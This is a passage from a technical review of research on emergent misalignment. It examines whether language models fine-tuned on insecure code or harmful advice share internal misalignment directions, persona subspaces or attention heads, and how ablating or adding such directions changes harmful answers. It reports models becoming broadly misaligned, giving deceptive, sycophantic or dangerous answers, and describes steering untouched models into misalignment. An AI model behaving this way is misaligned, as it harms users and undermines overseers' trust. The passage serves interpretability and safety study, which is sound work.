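The directions for medical advice and aesthetic preferences have a cosine of 0.80 even though the two datasets share no subject, so the directions probably don't just track the topic of the training data. Format seems to matter more. Rewriting the medical advice as code leaves it just as bad, but the resulting direction has a cosine of only 0.46 with the original direction.

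Noise in the estimated directions could account for some of this drop. The observed cosine is about √(ρ₁ρ₂) times the true one, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the cosines between each estimated direction and a second, independent estimate of it. Li and colleagues do not report these values. Code format lowered misalignment rates by 52.5% on average, so the estimates for code may rest on fewer misaligned answers. But with ρ = 0.9 for medical advice, noise alone would produce 0.46 only if ρ for the code version were about 0.24, and difference-in-means directions are rarely that unstable.

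The training method is a more serious alternative explanation. The two OLMo models whose directions had a cosine of −0.04 were fully fine-tuned, unlike the low-rank copies in the 2025 study. Drake and Eberstadt found that insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned under low-rank training but not under full fine-tuning on the same data. As the rank of the update rose, the model's shift aligned less with their persona direction, and under full fine-tuning the cosine changed sign. The training method may therefore have changed what the OLMo model learned from insecure code. But the models for financial advice and aesthetic preferences were probably trained the same way, and their directions do agree with the medical one, so full fine-tuning probably isn't the whole explanation. The disagreement could still be specific to full fine-tuning on code, and repeating the comparison with low-rank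 training would test this.

Behavioural evidence suggests that the form of the training data also matters under low-rank training. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers from each of twelve combinations of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (giving advice, tutoring, critique or summarising), then tested them on all twelve. Misalignment varied more with the task than with the topic, and it was usually highest on the task used in training. It transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both allow the model to tell the user directly what to do.

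Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in a small model trained on artificial sequences, where they could set the similarity of topics and tasks exactly. They measured the model's answers rather than its internal directions. But if misalignment learned on one task spreads only partly to another, there is little reason to expect both tasks to produce the same internal shift.

### Removing another model's direction

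Li and colleagues also tested the insecure-code direction on a copy of OLMo-3.1-32B trained on bad medical advice, using the eight standard questions from Betley and colleagues. With no direction removed, 4.48% of the answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own layer-32 direction lowered this to 1.30%, a 71% reduction. When they instead removed the direction taken from the copy trained on insecure code, the medical-advice model's rate rose to 15.28%, more than three times the original.

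Removing an unrelated direction should have had almost no effect. With a cosine of −0.04, the formula above gives a reduction of only 0.16% in the shift along the model's own direction, so the increase must have another cause. The insecure-code direction may carry something that keeps the medical model's answers aligned, in which case removing it would make them less aligned. This would fit the paper's conclusion that the direction does not represent misalignment in general.

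However, the increase could also occur if the direction makes both models misaligned. Removal sets the component to zero, which may not be its average on aligned answers. Suppose aligned answers average −6 along the insecure-code direction and misaligned ones average −2. If the medical model's activations are usually at −5, removal moves them to 0, past the misaligned average. The model would then become more misaligned because the direction has the same effect in both models. Setting the component to its average on aligned answers, instead of to zero, would distinguish these explanations.

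There is also no control with a random direction. When Nadaf removed a random subspace from a misaligned Qwen model as it generated answers, the rate of misalignment changed by only 1.6%. Arbitrary damage is therefore unlikely to explain a threefold increase, although removing a direction along which activations vary a lot could do more damage than removing a random one. Another weakness is that there are only eight questions. If they count equally, an overall rise of 10.8 percentage points could come from an 86-point rise on a single question.

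If the result holds up with more questions and training runs, this failure with one model and one donor direction refutes the claim that any misalignment direction will repair any other fine-tune of the same base model. It doesn't show how often transfer fails. It also doesn't show that code format is the reason, because the two datasets differ in topic and in how visible the harm is, and the medical model trained for three epochs instead of one. A donor trained on the medical advice rewritten as code would have isolated the effect of format. Removing the medical direction from the insecure-code model would show whether transfer fails both ways.

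### Distance from the training data

In place of a general direction, Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads to questions that the original model represents similarly to the training data. For each question they took the original model's activation a at the last token and compared it with μ, the average activation on the training prompts:

distance = 1 − cos(a, μ)

They then fine-tuned the model, gave it 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for harm from 0 to 100. They had kept only prompts to which a small Qwen model gave a harmful answer when told to be evil.

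The experiment covered twelve model-dataset combinations, with six models from the Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data. The average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

This correlation is much stronger than the one for individual questions, because the team sorted the questions by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20 and correlated the bin averages. If harm depends linearly on distance with independent scatter, averaging 20 questions divides the variance of the scatter by 20. The Pearson correlation between the bins was −0.718, so distance explained 0.718² = 52% of the variance between them. The ratio of explained to unexplained variance is about 1.06 for the bins and a twentieth of that, 0.053, for single questions. Distance would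 then explain only 0.053/1.053 = 5% of the variance between single questions, a correlation of about −0.22. Distance is thus a weak predictor for any single question, even though it predicts which groups of questions become risky. The reported correlations also come from the best layer for each model, although many other layers showed the same trend.

Open-endedness is a possible confounder. For the three advice datasets, questions that give the model more freedom in how to answer also tend to lie closer to the training data. Askin and colleagues found that fine-tuned models show more misalignment on prompts that leave more room for a plausible harmful answer, so distance may partly be a proxy for how much room a prompt leaves. Open-endedness does not explain the result for insecure code, where it is not clearly related to distance.

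The correlation also depends on the distance measure. For Gemma trained on insecure code, straight-line distance reversed the correlation's sign because it mostly reflected the length of the activation vectors. The harm scores are also imprecise, since GPT-5.4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) supports the general idea in a study with low-rank training. It used activations from before the narrow fine-tune to predict how aligned a Qwen model's answers to individual questions would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20 to 50% of the variance, far more than the 5% estimated for distance alone, perhaps because they used 150 measurements per question instead of one.

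Zhang and colleagues also found that the more a test question's activation overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more its shift during fine-tuning resembled theirs. In a middle layer, this overlap explained 73 to 84% of the variance, compared with less than 5% for random directions. In the last layer, it explained less than a third.

Li and colleagues appended random tokens to the eight standard questions, which left their meaning unchanged but spread the average harm score for one question over 52 to 74 points. Neither distance nor a misalignment direction predicted these changes reliably. In three models, the correlation with distance was between −0.06 and −0.12, and the correlation with the misalignment direction ranged from −0.06 to 0.69. A direction fitted to harm scores on the 822 prompts did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. This direction lies in the original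 model's activations, but the team fitted it separately for each fine-tune. A linear readout can therefore predict harmful answers even where no general direction does.

### Models told to be evil

If emergent misalignment is a switch to an evil persona, we might expect a fine-tuned model to behave like one that has been told to be evil. Li and colleagues compared four models trained on insecure code with their original versions, which they made harmful with either an instruction or eight examples of evil answers placed before the question. The table gives the correlation between distance and harm on the unfiltered set of 2,000 prompts.

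| Source of the harmful behaviour | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Mean harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | 27.7 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | 0.69 | 49.9 |
| Eight evil examples | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 17.5 |

Only fine-tuning gives the same pattern in every model. This is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona, because the two prompting methods also differ from each other. In OLMo, the instruction gives −0.66, almost the same as fine-tuning, while the examples give 0.77. If both prompts produce an evil persona, then such a persona has no consistent relation to distance, and the pattern cannot show whether fine-tuning produced one.

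### How the persona account can respond

A defender of the persona account could say that fine-tuning both strengthens the character and teaches the model when to adopt it. An instruction to be evil accompanies every question, but a fine-tuned model has seen the character only in certain contexts and may adopt it most readily in similar ones.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that misalignment can depend on context in this way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful dialogues. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt about coding preceded the questions, misalignment appeared and increased with the share of insecure code. But this result also fits the distance account, since a coding prompt makes any question more like the training data.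 A better test would use a context that suggests a malicious speaker without resembling the training data.

The low cosines do not rule out a shared persona feature either. Suppose two directions each consist of a common part and a part specific to their dataset, and all these parts are perpendicular. If the specific parts are twice as long as the common one, the cosine is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, close to the 0.18 for financial advice and insecure code. A cosine of −0.04 would require the specific parts to point partly in opposite directions. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o could be such a common part, since training on bad advice and training on insecure code both strengthened it. To test for a shared feature in other models, researchers would have to measure that feature separately after training on advice and after training on code.

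The steering results of Vetter and colleagues also support the persona account, but their training data contained only questions and answers, so the results do not show that the same features operate in models trained on code.

Realignment depends less on the training data than misalignment does. When Askin and colleagues retrained misaligned models on good answers, almost all of the twelve combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whatever task had caused it. The different fine-tunes may have strengthened one common character that any good data can suppress. Alternatively, models may return easily to the behaviour they learned in their original safety training because that training was extensive.

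The two accounts may not be rivals at all. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, with many different training settings, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on these and other subjects. For each pair of subjects, the rates followed approximately

Φ⁻¹(p_new) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

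where p_trained is the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject, p_new is the rate on the other subject, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = −1 and β = 1, for example, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would do so for 16% of questions on the other subject, and one at 84% would reach 50%. With all layers trained, models from different families fell close to the same line for most pairs of subjects, while the slope varied from pair to pair. Predictions for a model left out of the fit explained a median of 67% of the variance. OLMo was an exception, with a slope of 0.16 from sports to medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

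A single underlying quantity, z, would produce such lines. If fine-tuning raises z, and the rate of unsafe answers on subject d is Φ(a_d + b_d z), then eliminating z from the equations for two subjects gives a straight line whose slope is the ratio of their b values. z could be the strength of a persona, in which case b would describe how readily each subject brings it out. But z could equally be how much the model has learned from the data, without any persona. Mukherjee and colleagues use "persona" only for a consistent pattern of behaviour, and none of their datasets contains code.

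### How stable the effect is

A shared direction would be hard to interpret if misalignment changed with incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice failed to bring it back. They then noticed that the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written for the study, were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, risky advice could make realigned models misaligned again.

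The artefact was in the team's own safe data and had made the repair look more durable than it was. Nadaf points out that safe examples still lowered misalignment after the correction. The study therefore does not suggest that emergent misalignment is illusory, but it does show a risk for work on directions. If misaligned answers are systematically shorter than aligned ones, the difference between their mean activations will partly reflect length. Two fine-tunes could then have similar directions partly because their answers differ in length in the same way.

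*An Emergent Mirage* also looked for an internal sign of the onset of misalignment. Earlier work had reported a sudden turn in the path of the low-rank weights during training. Rao and colleagues saw a turn at around step 200 in the first round, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and later rounds showed only irregular oscillations. This counts against the turn as a general marker of onset. The study did not measure whether there is a shared direction in the activations, so its results are not evidence against one.

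A single rate of misalignment can also hide differences in behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous advice, with 3,202 test items. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

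Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so a rise from 60% to 72% counts as 0.3, because it uses up 30% of the room for a further increase. The team excluded test items on the subject of the training data and trained control models on good answers to the same prompts for twelve of the datasets. The controls showed almost no shift.

The rate on the standard eight questions tracked the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but not which behaviours changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The rate left about 40% of the variance in the behaviour profiles unexplained. This counts against the simplest version of convergence, because if all fine-tunes moved every model along one common line of behaviour, the rate would determine the whole profile, apart from noise. But many pairs involve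 different base models, so some of the differences may come from the models instead of the training data. Each combination of model and training data also had only one training run, and other work has found that emergent misalignment varies with the random seed.

Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the standard questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. That shift is uncertain because Domingues and colleagues scored discrimination against reference answers, so a loss of ability can look like prejudice. If a model gives no misaligned answers to a set of questions, those questions cannot be used to contrast its misaligned and aligned answers. Any comparison of directions between advice and code fine-tunes should therefore report how many misaligned answers each direction comes from.

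## What produces the shared misalignment direction

Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice shift along similar directions, although models fine-tuned on insecure code often do not. One possible reason is that the starting model already represents a reckless or malicious speaker and each fine-tune strengthens that representation. Testing this requires a direction estimated before any harmful training, because fine-tuning could have created a direction found in a misaligned model. Nadaf ran such a test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Haseeb and Tahir instead looked for the attention heads that produce the shift in three fine-tunes of a smaller Qwen model.

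### A persona subspace in the untouched model

Nadaf had the model answer 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) under a neutral system prompt. He then ran the model on each finished answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a dangerously reckless speaker and once after a prompt describing a cautious and helpful one. The answer's tokens were identical both times, so any difference in their activations came from the system prompt. Averaging this difference over the answer gives one vector per question and layer, or 288 vectors per domain across 24 middle layers. The four directions that best summarise these vectors span the domain's persona subspace.

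The overlap between two such subspaces is

overlap = ‖U_aᵀ U_b‖² / 4

where the columns of U_a and U_b are four perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.513 over the six pairs of domains, from 0.479 for medicine and code to 0.545 for finance and sports. Random subspaces would give 4/5,120, or 0.00078.

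The result is less specific than the comparison with random subspaces suggests. As controls, Nadaf built subspaces from prompts that contrasted writing styles or topics instead of speakers. Their overlaps across domains were 0.801 for style and 0.455 for topic, so contrasting two system prompts seems to produce a large overlap whatever the prompts are about. The persona subspace is still distinct from the other two. When Nadaf combined the four domains into one eight-dimensional core for each kind of contrast, the persona core had an overlap of only 0.182 with the style core and 0.097 with the topic core.

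This structure exists before the harmful fine-tune, but the model had already gone through chat training, so Nadaf leaves open whether pretraining or chat training produced it. Other results point towards pretraining. A working evil vector appears very early in the pretraining of OLMo-3. Zhang and colleagues could use activations from either the pretrained model or the chat model to predict which questions would draw misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt took a persona direction from one Qwen2.5-32B checkpoint and added it to another that shared only pretraining with the first. This made 2.83% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. The effect is small, but shared fine-tuning cannot explain it.

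### Removing and adding the subspace

For the interventions, Nadaf used up to four persona directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, and fixed them before training any model on bad advice. The main fine-tuning run used risky financial advice.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | With it | With a random direction or subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
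| Adding the main persona direction to the untouched model | 0.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| Removing the subspace from activations after fine-tuning | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Removing the subspace from weight updates during fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% | no such control |

In the first result, none of the 2,100 answers across three training runs was misaligned. The same intervention lowered misalignment from 25.9% to zero with advice on extreme sports, and it still worked after a second pass through the financial data. It also worked when Nadaf first removed the part of the subspace that overlaps with the direction for the default assistant.

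The random control is weaker than it appears. A random four-dimensional subspace holds less than a thousandth of an activation's squared length on average, while the persona subspace holds much more, so removing the persona subspace disturbs the activations more. Nadaf did not run a control that removes an equally large share of the activations.

The zero could also have occurred because Nadaf removed the subspace during training but restored it for testing. The model may have learned to give bad advice only when the subspace is missing, in which case restoring it would hide the behaviour. Testing the model with the subspace still removed would settle this, but Nadaf reports no such test.

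Drake and Eberstadt show that a model can adapt to an intervention present only in training. They pushed activations away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24% to 50% in the 7B version, while random pushes did not raise it. A plausible explanation is that training compensates for the push. If fitting the data requires a component of 2 and the push subtracts 5, the weights must produce 7, and the component stays at 7 when the push ends. Removing a subspace does not create this pressure to compensate, because the component stays at zero whatever the weights do.

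The intervention in Nadaf's study also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The share of financial questions answered recklessly fell from 90.2% to zero, although the plan had allowed a drop of at most five percentage points. The same alignment score determines both this share and the rate of broad misalignment, so anything that raises the score everywhere must lower both. A reckless financial adviser may also be one instance of the persona in question, in which case no intervention could remove the persona and keep the adviser. The model's answers remained fluent, but Nadaf did not test whether it kept its general abilities or could still portray bad characters on request.

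According to Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt removed a persona direction throughout low-rank fine-tuning on insecure code, and misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The model kept the narrow coding skill, so this reduction is harder to attribute to a failure to learn from the data than Nadaf's larger one.

Adding the direction to the untouched model caused misalignment that rose steeply with the amount added. At 20% of the typical activation length at each of the three layers, 5.6% of answers were misaligned. At 25%, 19.8% were misaligned, and at 30%, 45.4% were, which exceeds the rate in the fine-tuned model. At least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A direction available before fine-tuning is therefore enough to produce broad misalignment, but this result does not show that fine-tuning works through it. The direction comes from describing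 a harmful speaker, and adding it may do much the same as giving the model a forceful version of that description. Other directions can have a similar effect. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, made an untouched Qwen3.5-27B give harmful answers with directions taken from code fine-tunes and from advice fine-tunes.

Removing the subspace after training tests more directly whether a misaligned model depends on it, and doing so reduced misalignment by only 36% (95% interval 17 to 52%). Soligo and colleagues had achieved a larger reduction in a fine-tune of the same base model by removing one direction at one layer, but they took that direction from the misaligned model itself. The comparison is rough because the fine-tunes and test questions differ, but it suggests that the trained behaviour also depends on directions outside the pre-existing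 subspace.

### What fine-tuning writes into the weights

Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning strengthens the persona by writing directly along its subspace, in which case blocking such writing should prevent misalignment. Nadaf trained only the matrices whose outputs enter the residual stream and removed the persona subspace from every update to them. Misalignment stayed at 26.6%, and the model learned the narrow task about as well as it did without the removal. Keeping only the part of each update inside the subspace gave 11.5% misalignment, but the model also learned much less of the narrow task.

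The activations may still have moved along the subspace by an indirect route. Suppose a later layer in the original model already copies the activations' component along another direction v onto the persona direction u. Fine-tuning could then write along v, and the later layer would move the activations along u, even with a filter that blocks writing along u. Such a route would fit the idea that the fine-tune uses mechanisms already in the model, but Nadaf did not trace one. If the filtered model's activations did not move along the subspace at all, its misalignment would have to arise in some other way.

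Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the model's weights after training, and none selectively removed the misalignment. The tests measured misalignment by the model's preference between fixed misaligned and aligned answers, not by the text it generated.

The first edit was meant to remove a general tendency towards misalignment while keeping the ability to portray bad characters. It reduced the ability more than the tendency, but the difference was within the noise. The second edit subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three misaligned models. That component made up only 0.3% of the change, and subtracting it did not reduce broad misalignment more than the narrow behaviour.

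In the third, Nadaf edited six matrices in the untouched model to remove the persona subspace from their outputs, then added the persona direction to the model's activations. The preference for misaligned answers began to rise at the same steering strength as before the edit, as expected, because a vector added to the residual stream bypasses the edited matrices. A more informative result is that a newly extracted persona subspace lay about 97% inside the one the edit was meant to remove, so other parts of the model evidently still supply that component.

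All three edits translate the subspace into weights in the same way, so they are closer to one failed approach than three, and a different weight edit might still work. The models do share other directions in their weight changes. Nadaf identified eight output directions along which three advice fine-tunes had changed their weights most. In a new fine-tune, 17.1% of the squared size of the weight change lay along these eight, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. However, some agreement was likely because the new fine-tune and one of the original three both used bad financial advice.

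Blocking those eight directions during training reduced the rate of misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model's preference for convincing text in the voice of a bad character fell from 9.31 to 3.50 (in units of log-probability), but was 9.56 when random directions were blocked instead. The directions apparently matter more for writing such characters than for adopting one without being asked.

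Drake and Eberstadt report a more direct link between weight changes and a persona direction. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with low-rank updates, the share of the weight change's squared size that lay along this direction was 3.7 times what chance predicts. The figure was 1.7 for secure code and about 1.4 for full fine-tuning on insecure code. But the concentration disappeared along a persona vector built independently of their test answers, so the result depends on how the persona direction is estimated.

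Nadaf also argues that fine-tuning engages the persona structure from the first step. The evidence is a calculation of how the first weight update would change the preference for misaligned answers. An update from insecure code raises this preference more than an update from the same code presented as teaching material, but the difference is only about 7% of the effect the two have in common. An update from harmless chat raises it more than either. The calculation shows that the intent implied by the data has a small effect from the start, but it doesn't involve the persona subspace, so it can't show that the effect passes through it.

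### Why advice fine-tunes agree and code does not

Nadaf compared three published fine-tunes of the 14-billion-parameter model, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Their activation shifts from training had a similarity of 0.90, ranging from 0.84 to 0.94 across 24 layers. Random weight changes of the same form gave 0.11, which rules out that any three low-rank updates to one model would shift activations this similarly.

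Any three fine-tunes on advice might still give a value near 0.90. All three datasets come from one earlier study and consist of short questions with confident, harmful answers. Wang and colleagues attributed the similar effects of their own advice datasets to a common procedure for generating them. Fine-tuning on good advice in the same three fields would show how much of the 0.90 comes from the advice format and how much from the harm.

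For code-trained models, however, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found little or no agreement between the insecure-code direction and the advice directions. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Nadaf measured how far fine-tuning moved the activations, whereas the other study computed directions within each misaligned model and used OLMo instead of Qwen for its insecure-code comparisons. Still, the 0.90 result comes from three similar datasets and cannot be generalized to all narrow fine-tunes.

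The disagreement is puzzling because code was one of the four domains studied in the model before fine-tuning, and its persona subspace overlapped with the medical one almost as much as the other domains' subspaces did. The model seems to represent a reckless programmer and a reckless doctor in partly the same way. But fine-tuning on insecure code doesn't have to use that shared part. The intent is explicit in a description of a reckless speaker but only implied in an insecure program, and a model can fit such programs by learning bad coding habits.

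Drake and Eberstadt propose that training uses the persona as a shortcut when this lowers the loss more easily than learning the task separately. If so, updates with little capacity should rely on it most. In Qwen2.5-32B trained on insecure code, misalignment fell from 10.4% with rank-1 updates to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, even though the model wrote more insecure code at the highest rank than at the lowest. The higher-rank updates also fitted the training data better, so rank may not be the only cause. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

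This account would explain both findings. Bad advice resembles what a reckless speaker would say, so a model can fit it well by strengthening that persona, and three advice fine-tunes do so. Insecure code can also be fitted in another way, and which solution the model learns depends on the training method. Even when low-rank training on code produced misalignment, the model's overall shift had a cosine of only 0.11 with the persona direction, which therefore accounted for about 1% of the shift's squared length. On a separate set of texts the cosine was slightly negative, although still higher than for secure code. A shared component this small would be consistent with the low cosines between code and advice directions.

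Nadaf also tested in two ways whether the domains act on one structure. Training on financial advice raised the preference for misaligned answers to medical questions, and training on medical data did the same for financial questions. Splitting a fixed amount of bad data across all four domains, including code, produced misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for single domains, but the difference was not statistically reliable. A mixture of code and financial data produced misaligned answers 41.0% of the time, so code did not seem to counteract the financial advice, though this is one mixture in one model.

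### The same attention heads in three fine-tunes

Haseeb and Tahir compared attention heads across three low-rank fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, again trained on medical, financial and sports advice. For each fine-tune, they estimated a difference-in-means misalignment direction at layer 23. They copied the output of each of the 368 attention heads in earlier layers, one at a time, from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how much closer this brought the original's activation to the direction. They ranked the heads by the result.

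Three heads were among the top five in all three fine-tunes. Two are in layer 21 and one is in layer 18. If each top five were a random choice, a given head would be in all three with probability (5/368)³, and the expected number of such heads would be

368 × (5/368)³ = 125/368² ≈ 0.0009

This baseline is somewhat too low because heads shortly before layer 23 have the most direct influence on that layer. All the selected heads lie in layers 17 to 22, which contain 96 heads. Choosing at random among those 96 gives an expected number of 125/96², or about 0.014, which is still far below three.

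To test whether the heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model as each model generated answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
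| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The top five heads outperformed every random set in all three models, and the answers did not become less coherent. In the financial and sports models, these five heads account for about three quarters of the misalignment. The result is weaker in the medical model, where their advantage over random heads is 10.6 percentage points, with an interval from 1.7 to 20.2. The test used only nine questions, each with 16 answers per condition, so the exact rates may not hold for other questions.

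In the exchange test, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of the three common heads in one fine-tune with those from another. The outcome was S, the average log-probability per token of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. The share of the heads' effect that a donor restores is

(S_donor − S_original) / (S_own − S_original)

where the subscript names the model that supplies the head outputs. In the financial model, S was 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's heads and −0.037 with the medical model's heads. The medical heads therefore restored 0.070 of 0.120, or about 58%. Averaged over questions instead, the figure was 59%, the lowest of the six exchanges. The highest was 119%.

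The heads are thus largely interchangeable, at least for the preference between fixed answers. They may account for only part of how fine-tuning changes that preference. Replacing the three heads with the original model's lowered S by 0.06 to 0.12, while fine-tuning had raised S by about 0.29 on ten other questions.

Haseeb and Tahir's method makes the three rankings more likely to agree. They estimated all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. The directions are therefore likely to be similar from the outset, and the rankings largely measure which heads push towards the same target. The rankings would be more independent if each model wrote its own answers.

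### Shared heads and a shared starting model

Haseeb and Tahir also fine-tuned a copy on good medical advice, but they report no ranking of its heads. They only replaced the five heads selected in the bad-advice medical model, which changed the good-advice model's preference from −0.151 to −0.147. So these heads do not make the good-advice model prefer misaligned answers, but its training could still have affected them most. Fine-tuning this model on any advice might change these heads most, with only the content of the change specific to misalignment. Ranking the good-advice model's heads along the same direction would have been a simple way to check this.

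Copying a head's output also copies the effects of earlier layers on that output, so a head may appear important because its input changed, even if training barely changed the head itself. The study therefore identifies these heads as a common route for the misalignment signal, but not the signal's source, which could lie in different earlier components in each model.

Even so, these results are better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar directions are. Within one starting model, three fine-tunes send a signal through the same heads, replacing those heads reduces misaligned answers, and one model's heads can largely substitute for another's. The common starting model is probably why the same heads recur, which is consistent with a shared mechanism. Pretraining gave each head a particular role, and small updates are likely to use heads that already serve the purpose. The three runs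 also used the same optimiser seed, and Haseeb and Tahir did not test whether the heads recur with other seeds.

Researchers cannot extend the result to another model family by looking for the same heads, because the first head of layer 21 in Qwen has no natural counterpart in Llama. They would have to match heads by what each head attends to and writes. The strongest refusal heads are at quite different depths in Gemma than in Llama and Qwen, so a common route within one family is weak evidence for one across families. A test closer to the original experiment would be to fine-tune the same Qwen model on insecure code. If misalignment from code also passed through the three heads, the code and advice fine-tunes would share a mechanism despite the low cosines between their directions. If it took another route, the fine-tunes would differ in mechanism even though they started from the same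 model.

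## Misalignment directions across model families

Haseeb and Tahir found the same attention heads involved in three fine-tunes, but all three started from one Qwen model. Extending such findings to other families raises two questions. The first is whether each family has its own misalignment direction, which would support the recipe claim. The second is whether a direction from one family is also meaningful in another, which is the correspondence claim.

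There is reasonable evidence that misalignment directions can change how often models from several families give misaligned answers. Researchers have shown this with directions in GPT-4o, Qwen and OLMo, and Vetter and colleagues did so with persona features in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Much less work addresses whether these families share a mechanism or only a linear readout.

### The same insecure code in four small models

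Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, studied both questions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B and Ministral-3-3B (from the French company Mistral). Each model received nearly identical low-rank training on the 6,000 insecure-code examples from Betley and colleagues. Syed then ran 115 prompts through each model before and after fine-tuning, recorded the last layer's output at the last prompt token, and computed

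v = μ(fine-tuned) − μ(original)

The outcome is "code spillover", which a pattern-matching program measures by counting replies that contain code, code-like syntax or explicit references to insecure programming patterns. The table gives the counts out of 115, at the best of three steering strengths.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, direction subtracted | Original, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
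| Qwen | 4 | 70 | 32 | 14 |
| Llama | 4 | 83 | 32 | 4 |
| Gemma | 4 | 49 | 28 | 4 |
| Ministral | 4 | 55 | 17 | 4 |

Subtracting the misalignment direction lowered spillover by 21 to 51 replies across the four models. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random directions of the same length changed at most two replies. Gemma is borderline because one of four random directions had at least half the effect of the misalignment direction. An earlier run of the same fine-tuned models gave counts that differed by 5 to 11, so differences that small are weak evidence, but all four reductions are larger.

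### Code spillover and malice

Spillover is a poor measure of misalignment because it counts replies that contain code, whether or not they are harmful. It includes a harmless function written in reply to a question about power but misses a plain sentence in favour of enslaving humans. Syed checked 60 replies by hand and found no errors in the automatic count, but this confirms only that the program recognises code. Nadaf instead counts an answer as misaligned only if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

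The 115 prompts are also mixed. Sixty-two concern power-seeking, deception, manipulation or sycophancy, and eight are the standard questions from Betley and colleagues. The other 45 are harmless questions, neutral reasoning problems and 15 prompts labelled "coding", although Syed describes the whole set as non-coding. These 45 account for about a quarter of Qwen's spillover and more than a third of Gemma's. When Syed steered the models on 12 new prompts about topics such as deception, spillover fell from 24 to 5 of the 48 replies, but this test again counted code.

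Nadaf and Schreiber and Goldstein found that fine-tuning on insecure code produces little or no broad misalignment even in many larger open models, so there may have been little misalignment to measure.

Spillover and malice could still be related. In *Conditional misalignment*, a prompt asking for code-like answers brought out misalignment that ordinary questions did not. Writing code may therefore put such a model in the context where it misbehaves. Suppressing the code could then reduce misalignment too, but showing this requires rating each answer for harm.

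### Whether the direction marks the fine-tune itself

The direction contrasts two models rather than two kinds of answer. Syed reports that it separates their activations with 99.6% accuracy in all four families, which is 229 of 230 activations, with one from each model for each of 115 prompts. Fine-tuned Gemma wrote code in fewer than half of its replies, yet at least 114 of its 115 activations fall on the side labelled misaligned. The direction therefore distinguishes the fine-tuned model even when its reply contains no code.

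All four models have exactly one error, which is odd. The gap between the two groups is 18.6 standard deviations in Llama and 614 in Gemma, so a threshold halfway between them should make no errors. The threshold may have been set at the median instead. Some software takes one of the two middle values as the median of an even-sized list. If that value is the highest projection from the original model, and the rule counts values at or above the threshold as misaligned, that activation would be the only error even though the groups separate perfectly. Any fine-tune that shifts all activations far enough in one direction would produce the same accuracy, so the uniform result is not evidence that the four families share a particular geometry.

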